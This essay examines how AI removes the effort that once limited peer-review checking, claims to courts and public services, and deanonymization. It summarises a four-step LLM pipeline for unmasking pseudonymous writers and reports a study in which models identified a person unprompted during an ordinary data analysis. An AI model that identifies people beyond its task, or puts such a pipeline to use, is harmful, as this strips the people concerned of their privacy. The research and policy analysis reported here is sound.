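Checking can take the least effort in mathematics. If an author writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step, however long the proof is. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

Mathematicians can also use a tool called leanblueprint to divide a long theorem into a graph of smaller claims, so that many people can work on separate parts. Ma proposes that researchers in other fields publish a similar map of their claims, evidence and assumptions alongside each paper. Making the map would take extra work once but save every reader time. Because AI could also produce a plausible map, the extra work may not deter careless authors, so the map would have to make bad arguments easier to spot.

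Most papers have no equivalent of a proof checker. AI can write reviews quickly, and Wang and colleagues report that the AAAI conference used it to review 22,977 papers in less than a day. In another study, 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human review. However, its individual criticisms were less often correct. AI reviews also resembled one another more than human ones did, so a second AI reviewer would add less than a second person.

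Noticing that a paper is wrong is a harder test for AI. Dycke and Gurevych altered 133 accepted AI papers, either breaking the link between the evidence and a claim or making only superficial changes. The automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of alteration. In a 2025 test on 91 known errors in published papers, no model found more than 21% of the errors, and at most 6% of the errors that any model reported were real. Newer models may do considerably better.

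People who used AI to check research did not clearly outperform those who worked without it. Brodeur and colleagues asked 103 teams to assess whether research results could be reproduced. Teams without AI succeeded 94% of the time, teams assisted by AI 91%, and teams led by AI about 37%.

Authors can also practise on an AI reviewer. Yang and colleagues raised one's scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten by repeatedly rewriting papers in response to its comments, without changing the evidence. Better presentation might also sway a human reviewer, but an author can't ask one for fifty reviews before submitting. But rewriting the explanation can't make a failed test pass or make an invalid step in a formal proof valid.

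Some ordinary research can move closer to that standard. Luo and colleagues found that audits were accurate 55% of the time when the auditors had only the paper, and 82% when they also had the code, logs and records of how the experiments ran. A dishonest author could invent the logs, but a reviewer with the code and enough computing power can rerun the experiment.

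## Complexity that limited claims on courts and public services

Courts and benefits offices can't stop accepting claims for a month, as the curl project could with security reports, because people have a legal right to a decision. Many of these institutions still managed with few staff, partly because claiming was so difficult that many people with a good case never tried.

### Learning, paperwork and stress

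Researchers call this difficulty administrative burden and divide it into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists, who qualifies and what the rules mean. Compliance costs are the work of completing forms, providing supporting documents and meeting deadlines. Psychological costs include the strain of explaining the same problem to one official after another and waiting without news.

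*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes how AI could lower all three. A chatbot can already explain a regulation in plain language and write a formal appeal. Software that operates websites could also gather documents, track deadlines and press a slow office for an answer, though the paper reports no sign yet that people use it this way on a large scale.

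Demand also rose when earlier technology made requests easier. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports went up by 33%. Claims management companies have long submitted template claims in bulk for delayed flights and personal injuries, in return for a share of any payout.

Governments have based their budgets on past levels of demand. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on the share of entitled people who claimed in the past. If 100,000 people are entitled to £1,000 a year and 60% claim, the benefit costs £60 million a year. If claiming becomes easier and 80% claim, the cost rises to £80 million, even though the rules are the same and nobody has cheated.

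Staffing and deadlines depend on the same assumption. If each official can process 1,000 claims a year, 60 officials can handle the original 60,000. If claims rise to 80,000 a year, the backlog reaches 20,000 after one year and 40,000 after two. The officials soon can't meet a legal deadline that they used to meet comfortably.

### When a difficult form finds the right people

Some of the difficulty may be worth keeping for economic reasons. In 1982 Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an ordeal, such as a long queue or a tedious form, can direct aid to the people who need it most. Officials often can't tell who those people are, but somebody who will queue all day for a small payment probably needs the money. The time spent queuing is wasted, but because fewer people claim, the government can afford to give more to each person who does.

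Suppose a $300 payment requires a form that takes ten hours to complete. Someone who could earn $50 an hour doesn't apply, because the time is worth $500 to them, but someone who could earn only $10 an hour does, because they give up just $100.

This works because the form takes both people ten hours. If the poorer person is ill or reads badly and needs 40 hours, the form costs them $400 and they give up. A well-paid person who is used to paperwork might finish in five hours, at a cost of $250, and collect the payment, in which case the ordeal has selected the wrong applicant.

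Research that Schmitz and colleagues cite suggests that real procedures often work like the second version. Friction disproportionately deters people who are poor, have weak digital skills or are vulnerable in other ways. The problems that make people need help can also make it harder for them to ask for it.

In Germany, for example, the number of lawyers who specialise in welfare law has been falling for years, according to *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026). When one of these lawyers advises a client who can't afford to pay, the state pays €42. Such clients therefore struggle to find anyone to take a complicated case.

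If AI cuts the form to one hour for everybody, everyone in the example applies, including the ill applicant who used to give up. The agency loses a way to keep out the well-paid, but this matters less if it has other checks. A benefit that already requires proof of low income hardly needs a difficult form, while an ombudsman who accepts complaints from anyone may have relied on the difficulty of complaining to limit their number.

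### Eighty-four possible floods

Schmitz and colleagues use the term agentic flooding for a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service that AI use causes and that strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. To look for cases, they had language models search for affected services in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as tax, housing and health. The models suggested 2,288 candidates, and each had to pass three tests:

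- There is a specific and plausible way in which AI could make requests easier.
- Official statements or another good source show that demand changed in a way that fits.
- A government body or a reputable third party has publicly linked the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions passed the tests, and the third test ruled out the most candidates. Officials themselves pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases. The number of requests rose in 60% of the cases, their complexity rose in 90%, and both rose in half. In 87% of cases, the cause was people using language models to write legally sophisticated text, which they submitted themselves. Some letters to German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

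Schmitz and colleagues say their data can't show whether AI caused the surges or how common such surges are. They collected only positive cases. Only 25 of these have figures for several years, and some of those figures were already rising before ChatGPT existed.

They argue that any other explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. But the officials all read the same news about AI, so they may not have judged independently. An overstretched agency may also find it easier to blame a new technology than its own decisions or staffing.

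The 90% figure partly reflects what officials can see. A rambling complaint with invented case law looks like the work of AI, but a short online form looks the same whether or not AI helped fill it in. If AI helps thousands of people complete such forms, officials see only that demand has risen.

So far the strain has been modest compared with some earlier mass campaigns. Authorities in Germany and Japan, for example, dismissed AI-assisted responses to public consultations in batches, which they could do because many comments make the same point and the commenters don't each need a ruling. Requests for government records can be harder to handle in bulk, because an agency may have to search for different documents each time and reply by a legal deadline. A few organised campaigns in the dataset sent many such requests.

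### What makes a court vulnerable

Schmitz and colleagues also propose a risk matrix of 13 factors that make flooding more likely or more damaging. The table applies the main ones to Germany's social courts, which decide disputes over welfare benefits, pensions and health insurance. Most of the details come from *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), a report by the Hessisches Landessozialgericht, the higher social court in the state of Hesse.

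| Factor | German social courts |
|---|---|
| Can AI that people already have do the difficult part? | Yes, because free chatbots can write legal arguments |
| Can people easily submit the result? | Yes, increasingly online |
| How much effort did a claim take before? | A lot, especially for people who couldn't find a lawyer |
| How much can a claimant gain? | Often money for rent or food, with no court fee to pay |
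| Can the service expand quickly? | No, Hesse's lower social courts had 82 judicial posts in 2025, the same as the year before |
| Must it deal with every request? | Yes, even a hopeless claim needs a decision unless the claimant drops it |

Nearly every answer points to high risk. The most serious cases in the dataset shared two features: a successful request was worth a lot of money or obliged officials to do a lot of work, and the service had relied on friction to protect it. Tax returns have the first feature too, but a limit of one return per person each year would cap their number.

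Nobody has yet tested whether the matrix predicts which services will see a surge in demand. Schmitz and colleagues built it partly from services that had already seen one, including German social courts, so the courts' poor result doesn't confirm that the matrix can predict surges.

### A reversal in Germany's social courts

Official figures show a long decline in social court lawsuits before the recent rise. JM NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) gives the number of these lawsuits in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, and Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) covers one of the state's eight social courts.

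| New cases | 2016 | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | 23,289 | 27,879 | 18,593 | 17,067 | 20,330 |
| Hesse without health insurance | 19,049 | 17,159 | 13,890 | 14,269 | 17,213 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, lawsuits only | 80,052 | 89,384 | 61,792 | 60,671 | 66,308 |
| Duisburg | 13,343 | 13,812 | 10,396 | 9,570 | 10,850 |

The totals kept falling for two years after ChatGPT's release, then rose in 2025 but stayed below the 2016 level. The 2018 peak is misleading because hospitals and health insurers were suing each other over bills. Excluding health insurance cases, Hesse's courts received about as many cases in 2025 as in 2018. They had therefore coped with this many before, but the increase has been fast and is speeding up. In the first quarter of 2026, they received 6,138 cases, 46% more than a year earlier.

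Urgent applications, in which a claimant asks for a provisional ruling within weeks, have grown fastest. In Duisburg they rose 53% in 2025, from 705 to 1,080, and the surge began in the second half of the year. Sell reports figures from two welfare groups and a lawyers' association on disputes with job centres, the offices that pay basic income support. Between January and July 2026, urgent applications in these disputes were up 125% on the year before, and lawsuits were up 19%.

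The courts disagree about why cases have increased. The Duisburg court attributes the jump in urgent applications largely to AI and notes that many applicants had no lawyer. The Hessisches Landessozialgericht attributes the increase mainly to the weak economy and the cost of living, but says AI has made each case more work. The expert study that Sell discusses also names financial pressure as a possible cause.

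Disputes over basic support grew by 42% in Hesse in 2025, while accident insurance cases didn't grow. Hardship would explain the difference, but so would AI, because people on basic support have the most trouble finding a lawyer. Urgent applications can also be numerous without AI. The court in Duisburg received 1,273 about basic support in 2016, before chatbots could write them, and 728 in 2025.

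To separate the effects of hardship and AI, researchers would need to compare how many people come to court with and without lawyers. Hardship should increase both numbers, while AI should mainly increase the number without lawyers.

### Suing without a lawyer in the United States

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases since 2005, excluding prisoner cases and mass litigation. Filing a case costs $405, and the complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, which is hard for most people without legal training.

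For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer, even during the recession that began in 2007. The share was 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases had averaged 23,210 a year and reached 41,490 in 2025, while the number with lawyers on both sides hardly changed. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise in plaintiffs without lawyers, which remained after adjusting for earlier trends.

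Several details fit the AI explanation. The growth came almost entirely from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and employment discrimination, where much of the work is telling the story clearly. There was almost no growth in complex areas such as patents. All but six states had more of these cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. These results show that AI writing has reached the courts, but not how many of the additional plaintiffs used it, because the sample includes complaints by lawyers and too few by people without lawyers.

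A critic quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* objects that consumer debt has also been rising and that filings by people without lawyers grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. The recent increase is much larger, with annual filings 79% above their earlier average. Rising debt should also produce more defendants than plaintiffs, since creditors usually bring the suits, but the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone gained access to AI at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Still, the evidence for AI's role is stronger here than in Germany.

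The increase may be slowing. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a count of 29,323 for 2026 as of May. If the count follows the fiscal year, which starts in October, the annual total would be roughly 44,000 to 50,000.

Each case also contains more paperwork. Courts make a docket entry for anything they have to record, such as a motion, a reply or an order. In the second quarter of 2025, cases without a lawyer had 23.3 entries in their first 180 days, compared with 16.9 before AI. Because there were also more cases, total entries per court rose by 158%. Cases with lawyers on both sides had 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

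### Whether the additional claims succeed

The additional American cases were probably not all worthless, because the number of settlements also rose. Before AI, about 390 cases per quarter without a lawyer settled within 180 days of filing, and by the second quarter of 2025 more than 900 did. Settlements made up 20% of the cases resolved in that time before AI and 23% afterwards. Judges dismissed about 1,200 cases per quarter before AI and more than 2,500 in 2025.

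There were about 500 more settlements and 1,300 more dismissals per quarter, or 2.5 additional dismissals for each additional settlement, compared with about three before. By this measure the additional cases were no weaker than the old ones, although one would expect easier filing to attract weaker claims.

A settlement doesn't prove that a claim was good, because a defendant may pay to avoid a longer fight, and AI makes it easier to prolong one. People without lawyers still won outright in fewer than 1% of the resolved cases. The figures cover only cases that ended quickly, and they don't show which plaintiffs used AI or whether the same person would have done better or worse without it.

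In Germany, complaints against job centres often succeed. Sell reports that in 2025, about a third of completed lawsuits and between a quarter and a third of objections led to the job centre's decision being fully or partly corrected. An objection is the step before a lawsuit, in which people ask the job centre itself to reconsider. Mistakes or omissions by the job centre were decisive in 51% of the successful objections. Some people must have lived with wrong decisions because the process was too difficult, and the job centres kept the money.

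If new objections succeed as often as those did, between 25 and 33 of every 100 will lead to a better decision. But they may succeed less often, because people may already have been challenging the clearest mistakes before AI. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI has improved claimants' chances in the social courts.

The people who benefit are probably those whom the old process excluded. Duisburg's court says applicants use AI to overcome language barriers and make up for the shortage of lawyers. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), an essay by someone who worked at a Minneapolis firm that represents defendants, describes self-representation as a necessity for people without a lawyer. A template and a chatbot can get them a hearing instead of an immediate dismissal.

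### Mistaken claimants and deliberate floods

Many weak claims come from people who sincerely believe they are right. Hesse's higher court complains that claimants trust AI's legal assessment more than the court's. When a judge asks a question, claimants often answer incompletely and attach another long text with new false references. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) similarly describes standard arguments that people haven't adapted to their own case, though the Gelsenkirchen court considers AI use to be moderate so far.

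Lawyers used to prevent some of these claims by telling clients they had no chance of winning, which is why Hesse's court calls lawyers a corrective. Someone who goes to court with only a chatbot's help can get the documents written but may never get that warning. The essay from Minneapolis describes the resulting filings as more professional in appearance but still legally unsound.

AI doesn't always make a judge's work harder. The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* reports that the American judge Braswell often finds the arguments of people without lawyers clearer when AI has helped, despite some errors. One reason for the difference may be that German social courts investigate the facts themselves, so a short letter describing the problem can be enough and pages of legal argument add little. An American plaintiff has to put the facts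 into a usable complaint, so a drafting tool helps with something the court needs.

Deliberate flooding is less common in Schmitz's dataset, where most people acted in good faith. The exceptions include mass challenges to voters' registrations in the United States and AI-generated medical certificates in claims for disability benefits in Brazil. The certificates are ordinary fraud and work only if officials believe them, whereas someone who wants to paralyse an office can succeed even if it rejects every request. Courts have long dealt with vexatious litigants, who file one baseless case after another. Each case took work to file, so there were few enough of these litigants for courts to handle individually.

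It can be hard to tell from a text who wrote it or why. In *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, Wilkins (2026) reports that a Florida appeals court called a lawyer's filings "AI slop" and warned that abusive filing with AI clogs dockets. The lawyer denies using AI for court documents.

An office may have to read a request before it knows whether the claim is valid, mistaken or malicious. Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), a German judges' association, points out that courts must examine AI-written arguments carefully too, which can mean longer waits for claimants. People with strong cases can therefore be delayed by the time courts spend on weak ones.

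### Longer queues and unequal help

The courts with the best data show little sign of longer waits. American cases without a lawyer take about as long as before. In Duisburg, lawsuits finished slightly faster in 2025 than in 2024. In Hesse, they took 20.7 months on average, up from 20, while urgent cases got faster. Since urgent cases go first, a surge in them could delay other cases.

Hesse's lower courts may soon fall behind. They completed 19,851 cases in 2025. If new cases keep arriving at the pace of early 2026, about 24,600 a year, the backlog of 26,254 will grow by nearly a fifth annually. *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026) reports that the president of Germany's Federal Social Court has warned of a blockage, and state justice ministers are considering a fee.

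Britain's employment tribunals, which hear workers' complaints against employers, already have long delays. Freedman reports that claims rose by 39% in the year to March 2026 and that tribunals are now scheduling hearings for 2029. AI's share of that rise is unknown. A worker whose employer withheld wages may need the money long before then, and the employer faces an unresolved claim for years.

A free chatbot gives people part of the help that used to require a lawyer or an accountant, but it doesn't make access equal. The most capable AI agents cost money, and someone who can pay for both an agent and a lawyer can submit a long claim that an expert has checked. People who can't use digital services may end up worse off than before, because they face the same forms and wait in a longer queue.

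## The search effort that kept people anonymous and unwatched

Practical obscurity is the privacy of facts that are public but take a lot of work to find and combine, such as the personal details in paper court files. The work of identifying a writer similarly protected people who used a pseudonym, and the work of following a car protected drivers, whom the police could have followed on any public road.

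### Scattered records and a compiled file

The US Supreme Court made the idea part of American law in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI compiled such records on more than 24 million people from reports by police forces around the country. The journalists argued that Medico had no privacy to lose, because arrests and convictions were already on public record somewhere.

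The justices disagreed. They saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. If the summary had been as easy to get as its parts, the journalists would not have needed the FBI. The FBI could therefore withhold the file to protect Medico's privacy.

The Court ruled against people who were investigating possible corruption. The effort needed to search records can therefore hide a government contractor's past as well as spare someone embarrassment over an old shoplifting conviction. The ruling also left anyone free to search the records and compile their own file on a person. In 1989 this threatened few people, because the search would have taken weeks.

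### What it cost to follow somebody

The expense of tracking people once helped keep them unwatched. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what federal agents would spend to track one suspect's location, counting an agent's time at $50 an hour and excluding the purchase of equipment.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
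| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Tracking someone with a beeper takes two agents in a car around the clock. Tracking them with a GPS device costs far less, because agents are needed only to install and remove the device, which takes a few hours.

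The 28 days come from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for that long. Five of the nine justices wrote or joined opinions saying that such long tracking intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy, the usual test for a search under the Fourth Amendment. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He gave no figures and did not say how much cheaper surveillance had to become before the law should restrict it.

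Bankston and Soltani suggest that if a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, it has removed a protection that the courts should replace. This rule fits the Supreme Court's decisions. In 1983 the justices allowed beeper tracking on public roads, which is only 2.6 times cheaper than following someone with five cars. GPS tracking is about 295 times cheaper than using a beeper.

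The authors admit that ten is somewhat arbitrary. The result can also depend on how long the police watch, since for a single day GPS is only about 11 times cheaper than a beeper. Some of the costs are prices that a company chose, and T-Mobile charged $2,800 for four weeks of tracking that Sprint sold for $30. Still, the method gives people numbers they can check in place of a vague sense that surveillance has become easier.

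### From scattered posts to a name

To unmask a pseudonymous writer, an investigator had to read hundreds of posts, note every clue and look for a person who matched. A few weak clues can narrow the search to a handful of people. Suppose a commenter lives in a city of 500,000, works as a veterinarian and grew up in Portugal. If one resident in 2,000 is a veterinarian, the city has 250 of them, and if one in 100 of those grew up in Portugal, only two or three people fit the description.

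Researchers had long known that this could work. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Their method needed data in neat columns, such as film, rating and date. By 2023 language models could guess a writer's location, occupation or income from ordinary posts, but those details usually fit many people.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the remaining work. Their system performs the following steps:

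1. **Extract clues.** A language model reads an account's posts and summarises whatever might help to identify the writer, such as jobs, places, interests and habits of style.
2. **Search for candidates.** Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can then find the 100 closest matches among tens of thousands of people almost instantly.
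3. **Compare.** A model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest person or nobody. A stronger model then checks the choice.
4. **Decide whether to answer.** The model gives a confidence score, and the attacker ignores any match below a chosen threshold.

With a higher threshold, the system gives fewer wrong names but misses more people. Precision is the share of the names it gives that are correct, and recall is the share of findable people it names correctly.

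### How many people the experiments identified

To check their matches, Lermen and colleagues needed accounts whose owners they already knew. They chose users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, then removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. They also split Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves.

| Task | Candidates | Recall | Precision |
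|---|---|---|---|
| Name a Hacker News user by searching the web | anyone online | 67% | 90% |
| Find a LinkedIn member's Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45% | 99% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts across a gap of a year | about 10,000 | about a third | 99% |
| Match Reddit users between film forums by their film reviews | 9,781 | 3% | 99% |

An adapted version of the Netflix method found almost nobody in the last three tasks at that precision. In the LinkedIn task, searching by similarity alone found only 4%, so most of the improvement came from having a model read and compare the candidates, which used to require a person. The film result is low because the system could use only people's opinions of films, and almost half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, it found 3% of those users and 48% of the users who had mentioned ten or more films in both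 places.

The web search cost $1 to $4 per account. An investigator who needed four hours for the same job would cost $200 at Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour, which is at least 50 times as much and well past their factor of ten.

Identifying someone is harder in a larger pool because more people resemble the target. As the LinkedIn pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that recall would fall to about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, but the last figure is for a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested.

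In these tests every target was in the candidate pool, which a real attacker can't count on. Suppose someone tries to identify 10,000 accounts, and only 100 of the owners are among the candidates. If the system correctly names 50 of those 100 but also puts a wrong name to 1% of the other 9,900 accounts, it produces 99 false matches, and only about a third of its matches are correct. To reach 90% precision, it could make at most five false matches.

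Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one Reddit account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system would still find 9% of those matches, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct. But that would require no more than about one false match per million accounts without a match, and they tested only about 5,000 such accounts, too few to establish an error rate that low.

The targets were probably also easier to identify than most people. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and may reveal more in their posts even after software has removed the link. A more realistic test used Anthropic's published interviews with scientists, from which the company had removed names and other identifying details. Lermen and colleagues' agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and apparently got nine right and two wrong, though nobody could fully verify the matches.

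Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, identified six scientists from the same collection. They also revisited the Netflix data, using random samples of 1,000 users. Given two slightly inaccurate ratings from one user, GPT-5 found the right person 79% of the time, the older method 56 to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53%. With eight ratings, both models and the older method succeeded at least 97% of the time. So for neatly structured data, AI mainly removes the need for an expert who can write the matching program.

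In 2006 AOL released users' searches with the names removed. Ko and colleagues chose 40 promising histories out of 1.6 million, and an AI agent with web access made ten identifications that the researchers could confirm. Because they picked promising histories, their result doesn't show how many of the other users an agent could identify.

The effort of searching had also kept people from learning identities they weren't looking for. In another of Ko's experiments, a model received an anonymous table and a second table that had exactly one person in common. When asked only for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 still identified that person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced these rates to 7% and zero, though the models completed the analysis somewhat less often. Each table had only ten rows,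 so a match was much easier to find by accident than in a real company's data.

### Writers whom a model already knows

A model may not need to search if it read enough of someone's writing during training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for ICML, an AI conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had ever been public. For a sample of the reviews, adding the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt raised accuracy to 76%.

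Peer reviewers stay anonymous partly so they can criticise people who may later judge their work. An annoyed author could now paste a review into a chatbot and get a plausible name for the reviewer.

The same model gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. The rate ranged from 2% for people who had not posted in the forum during the past year to 69% for those with more than 500 posts. The model also named the author of every story by writers with over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of stories by writers without a profile there. Models almost never identified writers they rated as completely unfamiliar. Obscurity therefore still protects people who publish little. Prolific writers can't regain it by deleting old posts, because existing models have already learned from them.

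A username is not a legal name, and 31% would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. But the model's confidence helps separate good guesses from bad ones. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its reported confidence was 25% or more. It also made almost twice as many correct identifications on Reddit as Claude Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier.

Writers can partly hide their identity by having AI rephrase their text. Rephrasing cut Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying authors from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and from about 41% to 15% on a smaller set of private peer reviews. The content of a text can still identify its writer after rephrasing has removed their style.

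### Records that nobody had time to read

Governments hold or can buy far more information than their staff could examine. Bankston and Soltani estimated the cost of getting location data but not of reading it. Once phones and cars produced the data automatically, reading it became the main remaining expense.

Suppose an agency has the movements and web browsing of a million people, and an analyst needs four hours to turn one person's records into a profile. At $50 an hour, profiling everyone would cost $200 million and occupy about 2,000 analysts for a year, so the agency would profile only people it already suspected. If software could produce each profile for $2, profiling all of them would cost $2 million. Judge Richard Posner raised a similar possibility in a 2007 case on GPS tracking, when he compared mass surveillance to hiring another 10 million police officers to follow every vehicle.

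This possibility was part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He says the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. In his view, this is legal only because the law has not caught up.

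According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, said the military needed full access to any model in its sensitive systems, and that authority over operations belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

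The two sides may mean different things by mass surveillance. If the term covers only what the law already forbids, a contract limited to lawful purposes excludes it, and Anthropic's condition adds little. If it includes compiling profiles from data the government has bought, which Amodei says is legal, that contract would allow it. Parnell's statement that the department has no interest in surveillance doesn't make clear which meaning he had in mind.

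Anthropic and the government also disagree about who should set the limit while the law is unclear. The government's argument has some force, because voters can't remove a company's chief executive. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard, since the department can switch to another supplier, and Amodei offered to help with the transition. Anthropic answers that someone has to withhold the capability until Congress or the courts act.

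In March the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cancelled its contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the decision on 25 September, finding that the defence secretary had acted within his powers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling concerned the secretary's power to exclude a supplier and did not decide how far the government may go in compiling data about citizens.

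### Capability without documented victims

The experiments show that AI can identify many pseudonymous writers cheaply, but not that anyone outside a laboratory has been harmed by it. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could unmask dissidents, companies could link forum posts to customer records, and criminals could use profiles to tailor scams, but they present these as possibilities. The scientists in Anthropic's interviews did lose their anonymity, though only to researchers who kept their names secret. Amodei likewise describes what AI makes possible and doesn't accuse the department of having done it.

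Victims may never learn how someone found them. A person who loses a job over an old pseudonymous post can't easily tell whether a colleague recognised the story or a model matched the account to them. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence of safety, though it isn't evidence of harm either.

Licence plate cameras, an older kind of AI, provide better evidence. They let police look up where a car has been without following it. Officers have used them to stalk former partners, and false matches have led police to hold innocent people at gunpoint, according to the Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026). Stalking someone once required an officer to spend evenings in a parked car, but it can now take one search of data the cameras collected for another purpose.

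Language models could cause both kinds of harm. Even at 90% precision, a system names the wrong person one time in ten. If an angry crowd mistakes someone for an anonymous critic, that person may have trouble proving they never wrote the posts.

### Whether the law should cover compiling

A law that protects only secret facts can't prevent anyone from combining public ones. The alternative is to treat the compiling itself as an intrusion. The 1989 decision did this for one government file, and the five justices in *Jones* did something similar for a month of movements that any passer-by could have seen in part. In 2018 the Supreme Court extended the protection to location records held by phone companies.

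The legal scholar Orin Kerr calls such decisions equilibrium adjustment, in which courts tighten the rules when technology gives the police more power and loosen them when it helps criminals. But Kerr has also criticised the reasoning in *Jones*, because nobody has explained how to apply it to other cases. Alito wrote that the police had "surely" crossed the line before four weeks, but did not say when. The problem is worse for AI, because if a detective asks a chatbot twenty questions about somebody, each with a public answer, it is unclear which question should require a warrant.

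Bankston and Soltani's factor of ten removes the need to guess what the public expects. In *Search and Seizure Budgets*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023) propose capping the number of searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period. A cap would force the police to choose their targets no matter how cheap each search becomes, as the cost of following a suspect with five cars once did.

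Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, in *Privacy Nicks*, doubt that courts can restore the old balance. They distinguish "chops", which cause serious and immediate harm, from "nicks", which are small losses of privacy such as those caused by another doorbell camera. The law mostly ignores nicks, so people get used to them. Because the law defines a violation partly by what people expect, each loss that people tolerate makes the next one easier to justify. They recommend rules on how companies design technology, bans on some practices, and more attention to groups than to individual consent.

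Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that this is a slippery-slope argument. Courts have sometimes moved the other way, as when the Supreme Court strengthened protection for phone location records even though nearly everyone already carried a phone. Hartzog and colleagues reply that surveillance has kept growing even as privacy law has become stronger on paper. Their point about gradual change also shows a weakness in the factor-of-ten rule, which compares each technique only with the previous generation. Three successive fivefold drops in cost would make surveillance 125 times cheaper without ever triggering the rule.

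Any rule against compiling personal information would also have to allow for journalists, historians and people checking a landlord's record. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict them because it binds only the government, but that also means it doesn't protect anyone from an employer or a stalker. A broader law could follow the principle Surden recommends and forbid compiling only for harmful purposes, such as identifying an anonymous person to threaten them, but enforcing it would require proving the purpose.

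The justices in 1989 had a specific file to rule on. When Fable 5.2 identifies a reviewer from one page of text, no one has assembled a dossier that a court could order the FBI to withhold or a company to delete. The model's information about the reviewer is spread through the same network that it uses to answer every other question.

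## Scarce skill in attacking software and in laboratory biology

Most people could not break into a well-protected computer or produce a virus in a laboratory, even with the patience that was enough to search court files for a name or follow a car. Few people learned the skills to do either, and this protected everyone else. AI has already made attacking software much easier. The evidence on laboratory work is thinner and suggests a smaller effect so far.

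### Why most flaws went unused

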